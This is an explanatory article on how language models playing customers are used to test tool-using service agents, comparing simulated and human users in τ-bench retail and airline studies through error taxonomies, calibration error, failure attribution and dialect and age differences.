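# Simulated Users as Stand-ins for Error-Prone People in Agent Testing

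## How simulated users test an agent, and what counts as a user's mistake

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play the person who talks to an AI agent. The agent is also a language model, and it can call tools, which are small programs that look up an order, cancel a flight or issue a refund. Before customers rely on an agent, developers want to know how often it completes such tasks. Hiring people to hold thousands of test conversations is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks for conversational agents use a second model to play the customer.

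An agent has to cope with customers who mistype, leave things out, contradict themselves and make requests based on false beliefs. Some benchmark designers write such mistakes into the simulated user's instructions, while others rely on whatever the model produces. Either way, the score indicates how well the agent would handle real customers only if simulated users make mistakes in roughly the way people do, or if the difference doesn't matter.

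### The test loop

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design from which much later work starts. The Greek letter in its name is tau, for tool, agent and user. Each test begins with a task instruction, a short text that tells the simulated user who it is, what it wants and what it knows. In one retail task, the simulated user is Mei Davis, of postcode 80217, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. Davis must raise both requests together. If the shop will do only one, Davis wants whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both sums. The instruction also describes Davis as in debt, sad and very brief.

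The agent under test sees none of this. It has a written policy and tools for reading and changing a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. Under the policy, for example, customers can return or exchange a delivered order only once.

The simulated user (originally the June 2023 release of GPT-4) opens with a request. The agent either replies directly or first calls a tool and reads the result. The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls, and writes each new message from its instruction and the conversation so far. When the exchange is finished, it sends a stop signal. A program then compares the database with the one final state that the designers marked as correct, and searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. In the Davis task, the only permitted database change is the return of the water bottle, with the refund going to a particular credit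 card, and the agent's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Each check scores 0 or 1, and the reward is their product, so the agent fails the task if it fails either check.

The score does not depend on how the conversation went, so the simulated customer can phrase things in many different ways. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the drawback that an agent can break the policy by issuing a return without first getting the customer's confirmation and still pass.

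This method depends on each task having exactly one correct final state. If the instruction does not say which card Davis prefers, the simulated user may name different cards in different runs, and the comparison becomes meaningless. So Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction, ran it with an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcript and tightened the wording until they were sure no ambiguity remained. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones that the agent rarely or never solved. This is a sensible way to build a fair test, but it also removes the vagueness and wavering that partly make real customers hard to serve.

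τ-bench has a measure of consistency as well, pass^k, the chance that an agent solves a task in all of k independent attempts. If c out of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n; the benchmark score is the average over tasks. In 2024 an agent built on GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on the stricter measure with k = 8. The instruction and the starting database are the same on every attempt, so the variation comes from random sampling in the two models. Both of them, that is. Suppose the simulated user ruins one conversation in twenty by chance. A flawless agent would then score 95% on single attempts and only 66% over eight (0.95 to the eighth power), and the shortfall would look like unreliability in the agent.

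### One wrong order number

An invented customer, Dana Whitfield, wants to return a desk lamp from order W4410927. Dana has another delivered order, W4410972, which contains a floor lamp, and types that number by mistake. In the correct final state, the shop has taken back the desk lamp and everything else is unchanged.

A person might give the wrong order number because they swapped two digits while copying it from an email, or because they opened the wrong email. A scripted simulator does so because its instruction tells it to give W4410972 first. An unscripted simulator with the right number in its instruction will probably copy it, so the agent won't have to handle a wrong number. Some instructions contain no order number; Davis's has only a name and a postcode. If the agent asks for the number, the simulator may say it doesn't have it to hand, as a customer might, or make up a plausible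 one.

The agent now looks up W4410972 and finds a floor lamp. If it is careful, it reads this back and asks whether that is the lamp the user means. A person might notice the mistake, go back to the inbox and correct the number. They might also skim the message and answer yes, insist that the number is right, or give up and phone. A scripted simulator follows its script, and the model improvises when the script doesn't cover the situation. A simulator that invented its number has no correct one to find, so it can only invent another, admit that it has none, or go along with whatever the agent found.

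If Dana says yes to the floor lamp, the agent returns the wrong item with her approval and the automatic check records a failure, but it is unclear whether Dana or the agent is at fault. Designers who script mistakes can avoid this question with a solvability requirement, which means that a good agent must still be able to complete the task despite the mistake. Here the script would have Dana supply the right number as soon as the agent reads out what the order contains. This is fair to the agent, but it makes the simulated Dana more attentive than many real customers.

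A user error is something a user says, omits or does that departs from what that user wants or from the facts. A scripted mistake is a user error that the designers deliberately put into the simulated user's behaviour. A simulator error is a departure from the task instruction that nobody intended. Simulator errors are judged against the instruction, so a model told to give a wrong number commits one if it gives the right number. A model that swaps two digits without being told to also commits one, even though the mistake looks exactly like a person's.

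Only some simulator errors spoil a test. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, separately reports critical errors, which can make the task fail even for a correct agent. An error would be critical if the simulated user invented an order number that led a correct agent to refuse the return, but not if the user misspelt a street name that plays no part in the task.

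### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Psychologists described the difference between Dana swapping digits and Dana opening the wrong email long before anyone had such agents to test. James Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* classifies errors by whether the action went as planned. If it did not, the error is a slip (a failure in carrying out the action, such as a physician writing 5 milligrams for 0.5) or a lapse (a failure of memory, such as a nurse giving a dose late). If the action went as planned but the plan was inadequate to reach its goal, the error is a mistake, such as a physician adjusting a dose with the wrong formula. Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), which drew on roughly 1,000 recorded incidents, limits the word "slip" to actions the person did not intend, excluding errors in choosing goals or making decisions.

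Typos are slips, but omitted details are harder to classify. Reason traces omissions to four stages: a person may never plan to do the thing, may forget it, may drop it while acting, or may not notice afterwards that it is missing. Because omissions can arise at any of these stages, Reason expects them to be the most frequent kind of error, and reports that they are. A customer who forgets to mention the order number has had a lapse. One who leaves it out because they believe the agent can already see it has made a mistake. One who is waiting for the agent to ask has made no error, because waiting to be asked is a normal part of conversation.

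A contradiction can have several causes. If a customer asks for the refund on a credit card and later on a gift card, one of the requests may be a slip, or the customer may have forgotten the first request or changed their mind without saying so.

False premises count as mistakes because the customer says what they mean to say. For example, a customer might demand an exchange for a parcel that is still in transit, believing it has arrived. In *Performance levels and error types*, Reason divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones. People make rule-based mistakes when they misapply a rule they already have, as when a customer assumes another shop's returns policy applies. They make knowledge-based mistakes when the situation is new and they have no rule to follow.

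Slips and false beliefs call for different kinds of recovery. Norman observes that people catch many slips as they make them, so some part of the mind must be monitoring what the rest is doing. Reading the order number back to Dana gives Dana another chance to notice a slip. It does little for a customer who is convinced that the desk lamp was in that order. That customer needs new information, such as a list of what both orders contain. The agent sees the same wrong number in both cases, but a script in which Dana gives way at the first query tests only recovery from a slip.

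Human errors are not random either. Reason argues that they take recurrent forms and that particular situations bring out particular forms. In one of Norman's examples, a driver means to go to the fish store but follows the habitual route and ends up at home. Similarly, a customer-service user who has moved house might type their old postcode. A simulator that replaces letters at random might get the number of typos right, but it would never produce this error.

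A user who changes their goal has not made an error. If Dana decides halfway through to exchange the desk lamp instead of returning it, everything Dana said earlier was true to what Dana wanted at the time. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) called the assumption of a fixed goal simplistic. Its example is a traveller who starts with a vague idea of a cheap flight from London to Madrid at Christmas, prefers an airline only after being reminded of a frequent-flyer programme, and gives up the window seat when an aisle seat turns out to be much cheaper. The system's own answers often change the user's goal. The agent must follow the change, because acting on the abandoned request leaves the customer with the wrong order. A changed goal raises the same difficulty for the benchmark designer as an error does, because unless the script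 fixes the change in advance, there is no single correct final state to compare with.

### Error simulation before language models

Builders of spoken dialogue systems were simulating errors well before language models could simulate customers, but at first they mostly simulated the machine's errors. Speech recognisers made errors, so a system trained on clean simulated input would have failed in use. Fazel-Zarandi, Tiwari and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies*, review methods that inject errors into the audio, the phonemes, the text or the meaning. One text method, which Jost Schatzmann and colleagues proposed in 2007, aligns a recogniser's output with correct transcripts, counts how often each word or phrase was recognised as another, and reproduces those confusions. Möller, Englert and colleagues had already studied users'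 errors in *MeMo* (2006). They read transcripts of 24 people operating lamps, blinds and televisions by voice, and found five classes of error. Two were silence and wording that the system could not process. The other three came from misunderstanding the system: giving a command that was valid only at another point in the dialogue, asking it to dim a lamp that could only go on or off, or identifying a device by its position when the system had no record of positions. These conceptual errors, mistakes in Reason's sense, made up about 20–40% of the total. To simulate users' errors, they planned to take the correct inputs at each step of a dialogue, derive wrong ones from them by class, and set a probability for each, with later training on records of real use. They meant the simulation to reduce testing with people, not to replace it, and they conceded that one cannot always say whether the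 user or the system was at fault.

### Three questions of validity

A success rate obtained with simulated customers can support some claims and not others. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity depends on the claim someone draws from a test and the evidence for that claim. High accuracy on olympiad mathematics is reasonable evidence that a model can do textbook linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like a human expert. Similarly, the claim "this agent solved 61% of retail tasks with GPT-4 as the customer" needs little support beyond the run itself, but much more evidence is needed to claim that "this agent will serve 61% of our customers". A scripted wrong order number can be a good stress test of how the agent handles that mistake, even if nobody knows how often real customers make it.

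Researchers can check whether a simulated user behaves like people by comparing transcripts for message length, what customers leave out, how they err and whether they correct themselves. Salaudeen and colleagues say an evaluation has content validity if it covers all the relevant cases, which for a simulated customer include the errors. Likeness is hard to score. Schatzmann and colleagues describe tests that gave a simulator the same dialogue history as a real user and counted how many of its actions matched the user's. The better simulators of the time scored around 35%, against 20% for a crude baseline. But a believable reply can still differ from what that one user said, and Schatzmann and colleagues could not name a score at which a simulator becomes realistic enough.

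A simulator's resemblance to people may also not matter to the test result. A simulated customer may be far more polite than most people without the politeness ever affecting the database. A separate question is whether the simulator predicts the agent's success with people. Salaudeen and colleagues call this criterion validity, meaning agreement with an accepted standard. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies their framework to another field and drops criterion validity because that field has no accepted standard. Researchers studying simulated users can make the comparison by having people play the customer in the same tasks, although paid participants acting out an instruction are still not customers with their own money at stake. Comparing overall averages is not enough, because a simulator that makes easy tasks too easy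 and hard tasks too hard can still produce the right total. Calibration error is designed to expose this by measuring the gap between success rates with simulated users and with people in each group of similarly difficult tasks, then averaging the gaps.

Schatzmann and colleagues describe dialogue systems that learned their strategies from simulated users and scored well with them. Because the simulated users always answered everything, the systems learned to ask for origin, destination, date, time, airline and seat all at once. Strategies learned from a poor simulator did well when tested on it but failed on better ones. Consistent scoring does not prevent this problem. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that raters who agree perfectly about distorted conversations have only agreed about the distortion, and the same is true of a perfectly consistent automatic check.

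A simulator can predict an agent's success rate exactly and still mislead developers about why the agent fails. Suppose an agent fails 40 of 100 conversations with people and 40 of 100 with simulated users. With people, most failures happen because the agent accepts wrong order numbers without checking them. With simulated users, most happen because the user says they are satisfied and ends the conversation before the agent has made the refund. A developer who fixed the failures found in simulation would still have an agent that accepts wrong order numbers. In Salaudeen and colleagues' terms, this is a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what its makers intend. Someone has to read both sets of transcripts to work out what went wrong in each, because pass rates don't show why the agent failed.

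## The four-country retail study of people and simulated users

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared how often an agent succeeded on the same τ-bench retail tasks with simulated users and with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They then read failed conversations from both groups to see who had made the mistakes. The agent was always GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have long outperformed, so the differences between kinds of user matter more here than the success rates.

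### One set of instructions for both

The study used 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. To measure difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues ran the agent five times on each task with a simulated user and counted the successes, so the levels range from 0% to 100% success in steps of 20 percentage points. In one task that the agent failed all five times, the customer regrets buying a 500 ml water bottle and wants to exchange it for the 1,000 ml bottle from another recent order, in a different material if necessary. In one that the agent completed all five times, the customer wants the cheapest desk lamp instead of the one they ordered, with the difference refunded to a gift card, and asks how much they will get back.

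People and simulated users worked from the same task instructions, in which Seshadri and colleagues had replaced customers' names with codes and removed remarks about character, such as a line calling the customer detail-oriented. Each participant did four tasks on a chat page. Participants were to pursue every request in the instructions and invent nothing beyond them. They could tell the agent they were unsure, but were otherwise to talk as they normally would.

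Conversations with simulated users were about as long as those with people. They averaged 16.2 turns, with about 13 words in each user message, while the averages for the various groups of people were between 14 and 16 turns and between 11 and 15 words. But the simulated users were much more polite, saying please, thank you or sorry in 39.2% of their messages, compared with 19.9% for people. They also asked questions in 18.8% of their messages, compared with 9.8% for people.

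### Changing only the simulator

The same agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. A developer who tested last month's agent with one simulator and this month's with another could easily mistake a gap of that size for progress.

Some of the spread may be chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that the success rate from a single run of an agent benchmark varies by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The nine-point spread is larger, but the comparison is loose because random variation depends on how many tasks and runs go into each score.

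Other benchmarks seem less sensitive to the choice of simulator model. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where the agent asks a simulated user for clarification, a GPT-5.5 agent's scores on two measures of success had standard deviations of only 2.2 and 1.4 points across simulator models. The contrast with Seshadri and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because a standard deviation is always smaller than the range. Five simulators with a standard deviation of 2.2 points would typically span about 5 points. A simulator that mainly answers the agent's questions probably also has less room to steer the conversation than one that opens it, makes all the requests and decides when to stop.

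Seshadri and colleagues also kept the model fixed and changed only the simulated user's identity, by adding a first name and a city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. The agent solved 55.6% of tasks for simulated users from India, 51.1% for those from Kenya and 47.8% for those from Nigeria. The conversations contained no obvious stereotyped language or cultural references that could explain the differences. The margins of error are 4 to 7 points, so the order of the countries may be due to chance.

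### Calibration error, with numbers

To see whether simulated users predict how the agent will do with people, Seshadri and colleagues compared the two success rates within each difficulty group. Call the agent's success rate in group b with people H_b and its success rate with simulated users S_b. With B groups,

calibration error = (1/B) × Σ |H_b − S_b|

For example, in the group of tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time, a gap of 30.8 points. In the group where it succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time, a gap of 21.0 points. The average of these two gaps is 25.9 points.

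The agent scored lower with simulated users than with people on the first group, and higher on the second. Averaged over both groups, it scored 30.0% with simulated users and 34.9% with people, so a developer who saw only those totals would think the simulator was off by about 5 points.

Across the study, tests with simulated users underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. When Seshadri and colleagues compared countries, simulated and human results agreed best in the 20% and 40% groups, while tests with simulated users consistently overestimated performance on the easiest tasks.

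### How much of the gap is luck

Five runs is a small number, and some of this pattern could arise even if people and simulated users behaved identically. The reasoning that follows is about the study and is not one of its results.

A task is in the 0% group because the agent failed it five times out of five. If the agent's true success rate on a task with simulated users were 20%, it would still fail five times in a row about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The agent was therefore probably just unlucky on some tasks in this group, and would sometimes succeed on them with people too. Luck can only make this group's measured rate too low, because no true rate is below zero. If the true rates of retail tasks range evenly from 0 to 100%, tasks that score 0 out of 5 have an average true rate of one in seven, or 14%. On that assumption, the real gap on the hardest tasks is nearer 17 points than 31. Similarly,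 luck can only make the 100% group's measured rate too high, so it may explain part of why the agent succeeds more often with simulated users than with people on easy tasks.

Sorting tasks by lucky and unlucky runs doesn't explain the drop in the 60% group. A score of 3 out of 5 can be too high or too low, and on the same assumption such tasks have an average true rate of 57%, which is still well above the 39.0% that the agent achieved with people. With only three tasks in the group, their true average could easily be 10 points away from 57% in either direction, but it would take considerable bad luck to produce the whole drop. The 60% group is therefore better evidence than the larger gap on the hardest tasks.

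By the same arithmetic, difficulty labels this noisy would give even a simulator that matched people perfectly an expected calibration error of at least 8 or 9 points. Seshadri and colleagues read a value of 18.9 as a sign of an especially poor stand-in, and that is well above the minimum. Differences of a few points are weaker evidence of how well a simulator matches people.

In a follow-up experiment, Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be polite at most once or twice per conversation and ran the 18 tasks again. The overall success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, a difference of three conversations in 90, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty group. They conclude that estimates of difficulty are sensitive to the prompt. But if the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly, five new runs of each task with the old prompt would also move about 11 tasks by chance.

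The study's stated limitations are that it used only English, one domain and one agent, and compared ages only in the United States. They do not include the noise from using five runs, most of which more runs would have removed. Yao and colleagues used 40 runs per task for the original benchmark. With that many, a task with a true success rate of 20% would score zero in about one of every 7,500 sets of 40 runs.

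### Who causes the failures

The most important result is about why conversations failed. Seshadri and colleagues took 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for task difficulty, and judged by hand who was responsible for each failure.

| Cause of the failure | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 (48.9%) | 11 (24.5%) |
| User | 18 (40.0%) | 28 (62.2%) |
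| Both | 1 (2.2%) | 5 (11.1%) |
| Other | 4 (8.9%) | 1 (2.2%) |

The user was the most common cause of failure when people talked to the agent, but the agent was the most common cause when the users were simulated. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that simulated users follow their instructions more precisely or adapt more readily to what the agent says, which leaves the agent's execution as the most likely source of failure. People misunderstand, speak ambiguously and do only part of what the agent asks.

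Forty-five failed conversations in each group are enough to suggest a difference but not to measure it well. The 95% interval for the share of failures caused by the user alone runs from about 48% to 75% with people and from 27% to 55% with simulated users. The difference is 22 points, with an interval from about 2 to 42. Including failures where user and agent were both to blame, users contributed to 33 of the 45 failures with people and 19 of the 45 with simulated users, a difference of 31 points that is safely above zero. Agents contributed to 16 and 23 failures respectively, a gap that could be due to chance. The evidence that people cause a larger share of failures than simulated users do is therefore firmer than the evidence that agents cause a smaller share when they talk with people.

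If users cause more failures, the agent's share of failures falls even when the agent makes just as many mistakes, so its lower share with people doesn't mean that it made fewer mistakes with them.

A developer who reads only the simulated failures will still draw the wrong lesson. The agent is at fault in about half of them, so the developer would naturally work on its execution, such as choosing the right item or passing the right arguments to a tool. That work would address a quarter of the failures with people, or a third if those with shared fault are included. More would depend on how the agent handles a customer who skips a request or agrees to something they didn't want. The agent might repeat the whole order before acting, or ask whether anything is missing. If the simulated user rarely makes such errors, the developer has no reason to add these steps, and they may even look like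 wasted turns.

The shares also depend on how one assigns blame. In 2024, Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed GPT-4o conversations with simulated users. They attributed 4 failures to faulty task instructions, 36 to the agent and none to the simulated user. In one of the 36, the customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter. The agent picked the wrong lamp, and the simulated user approved it without checking its features. Yao and colleagues counted this as the agent's failure, although they conceded elsewhere in the paper that the unchecked approval was a weakness of the simulator, and another reader could reasonably have blamed both.

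A newer analysis attributes a far smaller share of failures to human users. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, examined 483 conversations between people and a GPT-5.2 agent on τ²-Bench's airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 61% of them, and users caused only about 21% of the roughly 190 failures. Sampling error can't explain the difference from 62.2%. A better agent doesn't explain it either, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes of its own should leave users responsible for a larger share of the failures.

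The two studies differed in tasks, participants and method. Kantharuban and Mueller used a language model to help assign causes, and researchers checked three batches of 100 conversations and corrected the categories. Seshadri and colleagues read everything themselves. Kantharuban and Mueller also found a smaller difference between people and the benchmark's standard simulated user. The user's share differed by 8 to 14 points, depending on the model that played the user.

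The 62.2% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often users are to blame in general. The contrast between 62.2% and 40.0% is more reliable because the same readers judged both sets of conversations, although they may sometimes have recognized the simulated users by their politeness.

### What the agent gets wrong

Seshadri and colleagues also compared the agent's final actions and answers with the correct ones. An argument error is the right action with the wrong details, such as a return of the wrong item. The agent can also miss a required action or take an extra one. In an output error, the agent omits or misstates information the customer needed. The table below gives the percentage of all conversations with each error, so one conversation can count in several columns. All the people in the table were aged 18 to 34.

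| User | Argument | Missing action | Extra action | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 32.2 | 17.8 | 5.6 | 31.4 |
| US, Standard American English | 27.9 | 15.8 | 7.6 | 18.9 |
| India | 33.3 | 18.2 | 7.9 | 20.4 |
| Nigeria | 33.8 | 22.3 | 10.8 | 21.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 36.8 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| Kenya | 38.5 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 23.6 |

Simulated users fell within the human range for argument errors and missing actions, but extra actions were rarer with them than with any group of people. An extra action changes something in the shop's database that should have stayed the same, so testing with simulated users makes the agent look safer in this respect than it is.

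Output errors were more common with simulated users than with any human group. The reason is unclear. Simulated users asked questions about twice as often as people did, so it seems unlikely that they forget to ask for the figures they are supposed to want. A developer testing with them would see wrong or missing information in nearly a third of conversations and put effort into a problem that is less common with people.

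### Dialect and age

The table also shows differences between groups of people. In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared speakers of Standard American English with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. The agent succeeded less often with AAVE speakers, and simulated users predicted its results less accurately for them. The gap in argument errors grew with age, from 9 points among people aged 18 to 34 to 23 points among those over 55. Between those age groups, argument errors fell from 27.9% to 23.2% for speakers of Standard American English but rose from 36.8% to 45.8% for AAVE speakers.

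Participants reported their own dialect, and the study kept only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE. Its statistical model controlled for education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but it cannot separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the two groups.

The agent failed more often with one group, but AAVE speakers and the others differed little on simple counts of conversational style. AAVE speakers averaged 12.4 words per message, and the others averaged 12.6. AAVE speakers used polite phrases in 19.7% of messages and asked questions in 10.0%, compared with 19.1% and 11.6% for the others. A designer could therefore adjust a simulated user to match people on all three counts without reproducing whatever caused the extra failures.

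The evidence doesn't establish that some groups make more errors than others, because Seshadri and colleagues reported the causes of failure for people as a whole, not by dialect or country. An agent can return the wrong item because the customer named the wrong one or because the agent misread a correct request. Some of the extra failures may therefore reflect an agent that has trouble with the way certain people write. The results do show that there is no single human standard for a simulated user to match. A simulator that erred exactly like young speakers of Standard American English would still give a misleading picture of how the agent serves older AAVE speakers.

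The two adjustments to the simulator's prompt had mixed effects across groups. Making the simulator less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers, 6.2 for Indian participants and 4.2 for Kenyans, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerians. Adding a local name and city moved the simulator 7.9 points closer to Indian participants but 8.6 points further from Kenyans. Because the difficulty groups are noisy, these changes are weak evidence that either prompt helps or harms any particular group.

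### Customers who were playing a part

The participants had read a description of somebody else's wishes and did not want to return anything themselves. Some of their errors must have come from misreading the description.

In one task from the 40% group, the customer has placed an order for more than $1,160 and finds only $1,131 left on their card. They want to split the payment across two cards. If that is impossible, they want to know which item costs the most and whether they can cancel only that. If they can't, they want to switch every item to its cheapest version, as long as this brings the total down to $1,131. Otherwise, they want to cancel the order. A customer who was really short of money would work this out during the conversation and would be unlikely to forget why they got in touch. A study participant has to remember the whole sequence or keep rereading the text. Skipping a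 step counts as a user error, but it may reflect the participant's reading comprehension more than how they shop.

The set-up also ruled out many errors that customers make. Participants received the details they needed and had to stick to them, so they could not copy an order number from the wrong email or insist they had bought something they had only looked at.

This objection limits what the study can show about customers. It weakens the comparison itself less, because both kinds of user worked from the same text and the simulated users still failed to predict the agent's results with people. But real customers usually remember what they want, so a language model that reliably repeats its instruction may resemble them more closely than a distracted participant does. If most of the 28 user-caused failures came from misread instructions, the simulated users would be closer to real customers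 than the comparison suggests. Sorting those failures by cause would help settle this.

*Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) provides some older evidence on how role-players differ from real users. It compared calls to an automated telephone service for bus times in Pittsburgh, 102 of them from recruits who had set journeys to ask about and 200 from the public. The recruits completed 80.7% of their calls and the public 67%, even though one of the three set journeys needed a change of bus, which the system could not handle properly. The study counted a call as complete once the system had looked up and reported a result, whether or not it was correct. The recruits stayed on the line longer and said more, while real callers interrupted more and asked for help more often. Ai and colleagues concluded that recruits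 were more patient and tried harder.

Black, Burger and colleagues also found a drop in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010*, where they checked the answers by hand. Three competing systems took calls first from speech researchers with set scenarios and then from the public. Completion fell from 64.9% to 60.3% for one system, from 74.6% to 71.9% for another, and from 89.4% to 64.6% for the third, which dropped from first place to second. Much of the third system's drop came from speech recognition errors, which were far more frequent with real callers and don't occur in typed chat.

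If retail chat resembles the bus line, study participants are easier to serve than real customers, and the agent's success rates with people in the four-country study are higher than they would be with real customers. Neither telephone study recorded who caused the failures, so the share caused by users could be higher or lower among real customers.

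## The comparison of 451 people with 31 simulators

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks, which include airline bookings as well as retail orders, with 451 people and 31 simulated users. The four-country study covered 18 retail tasks. "Sim2Real gap" is a robotics term for the difference between how a robot performs in simulation and in the physical world. The agent, GPT-5.2, solved 63.6% of tasks with people. It solved more with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%.

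### Three batches of people

Zhou and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three separate groups worked through the same 165 tasks, producing 495 conversations. Participants read the task instruction beside a chat window, played the customer, typed a stop command when they thought the task was finished, and then answered a survey about the agent. The researchers could also compare the three groups with each other, and the agreement between them gives a realistic upper limit on how closely a simulator should be expected to match people.

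Of the 31 simulators, 18 were proprietary models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nine were open models. The other four were models fine-tuned to behave like users or to sound human.

Two details of the set-up affect the comparison. Participants could see traces of the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which τ-bench hides from its simulated customer. GPT-5 also screened the human conversations and rejected those in which the participant had ignored the instruction, invented facts or rushed the survey. One of the researchers independently judged 51 conversations, and GPT-5 had rejected 9 of the 11 that the researcher considered bad and 6 of the 40 considered good. Some such check is necessary with paid participants, but a bored participant who skips a request looks much like a customer who forgets one, so the screening probably removed some user errors that a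 study of realism should keep.

### How the index works

Zhou and colleagues summarise each simulator's likeness to people in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100, the average of six scores. Four of these describe behaviour:

- communication style, such as message length and politeness
- information pattern, or how much the customer reveals and how early
- clarification, which covers questions, doubt and certainty
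- error reaction, which covers emotion, accusations and changes of approach

Each dimension combines several measures, most of them the percentage of the customer's messages with some feature. If M is the simulator's figure and H the figure for people, then

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs. The similarity is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 47.6. Two equal rates would score 100. The score for a dimension is the average similarity across its measures.

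The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by the agent's average success over all the simulators, a measure of difficulty, so their groups depend much less on luck than groups based on five runs. The sixth score measures how closely the simulated user's survey answers match those of people. The table gives the components for a few simulators and, in the first row, for people compared with other people. It shows calibration error as a fraction, so 0.119 means 11.9 points.

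| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Calibration error | Survey | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| CoSER-8B (fine-tuned) | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 0.109 | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| UserLM-8B (fine-tuned) | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 0.140 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
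| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator, 16.7 points below people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing the customer, except within the GPT family. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved less like people than almost any other simulator, yet its calibration error was as low as that between groups of people. GPT-5.1 had the highest reaction score, 88.1, and a calibration error of 0.172. Across the 27 general-purpose simulators, the correlation between the average of the four behavioural scores and the calibration error is 0.03, calculated from the published figures. For these models and measures, behaving like a customer and predicting how the agent will do with customers seem to be nearly separate abilities,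 so an index that averages the two is a poor guide for a developer who needs only one of them.

### Behaviour that could make the agent's task easier

Zhou and colleagues describe the general-purpose simulators as an "easy mode" for the agent. Several of the differences they found could plausibly make the agent's task easier.

Messages of three words or fewer made up 29.0% of people's turns and 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one retail task, returning an air purifier took a participant eight turns and GPT-4o three. Before the refund, GPT-4o confirmed that the return was only for the purifier, repeated the order number and asked for the money through PayPal. An agent that had picked the wrong item or payment method could have noticed the mistake from these details, but not if a customer had only typed "yes".

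Simulators also tend to supply details before the agent asks for them. UserLM-8B included an average of 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people. An agent that has the order number from the start can look the order up immediately, without having to work out which order the customer means or decide whether to ask or guess. Yet the agent did worse with UserLM-8B than with people, so volunteering details is not enough to make a simulated customer easy to serve. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored in the mid-80s on information pattern, which was their most humanlike dimension or close to it. For the better general-purpose simulators, early disclosure is therefore a weaker explanation than short messages.

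GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the rate for people, even where its instruction left no room for doubt. A careful agent might respond by checking the details again, which would prevent some errors, but it might also treat a firm request as optional. UserLM-8B expressed uncertainty less often than people, in 3.0% of its messages, and certainty more often, in 10.6% compared with 1.0% for people. Customers who are so rarely unsure could leave the agent with less to find out.

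The last difference is in how customers respond when something goes wrong. People used more accusatory language than any simulator did. GPT-4o showed signs of changing its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. In one airline task, a participant gave a reservation number for the wrong trip, apologised and supplied another. When that didn't work either, the participant answered "No" and then twice wrote "Wrong reservation", so the agent learned only that it had the wrong booking. In the same task, GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right trip and suggested where to start.

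But an agreeable customer can also approve a wrong change. The agent had just explained that the second reservation was for a trip between Seattle and Dallas, not New York to Chicago, and GPT-4o's reply still approved adding three bags to it. If the bags belonged on the other trip, that approval was a mistake, and the participant's blunt refusal was more useful.

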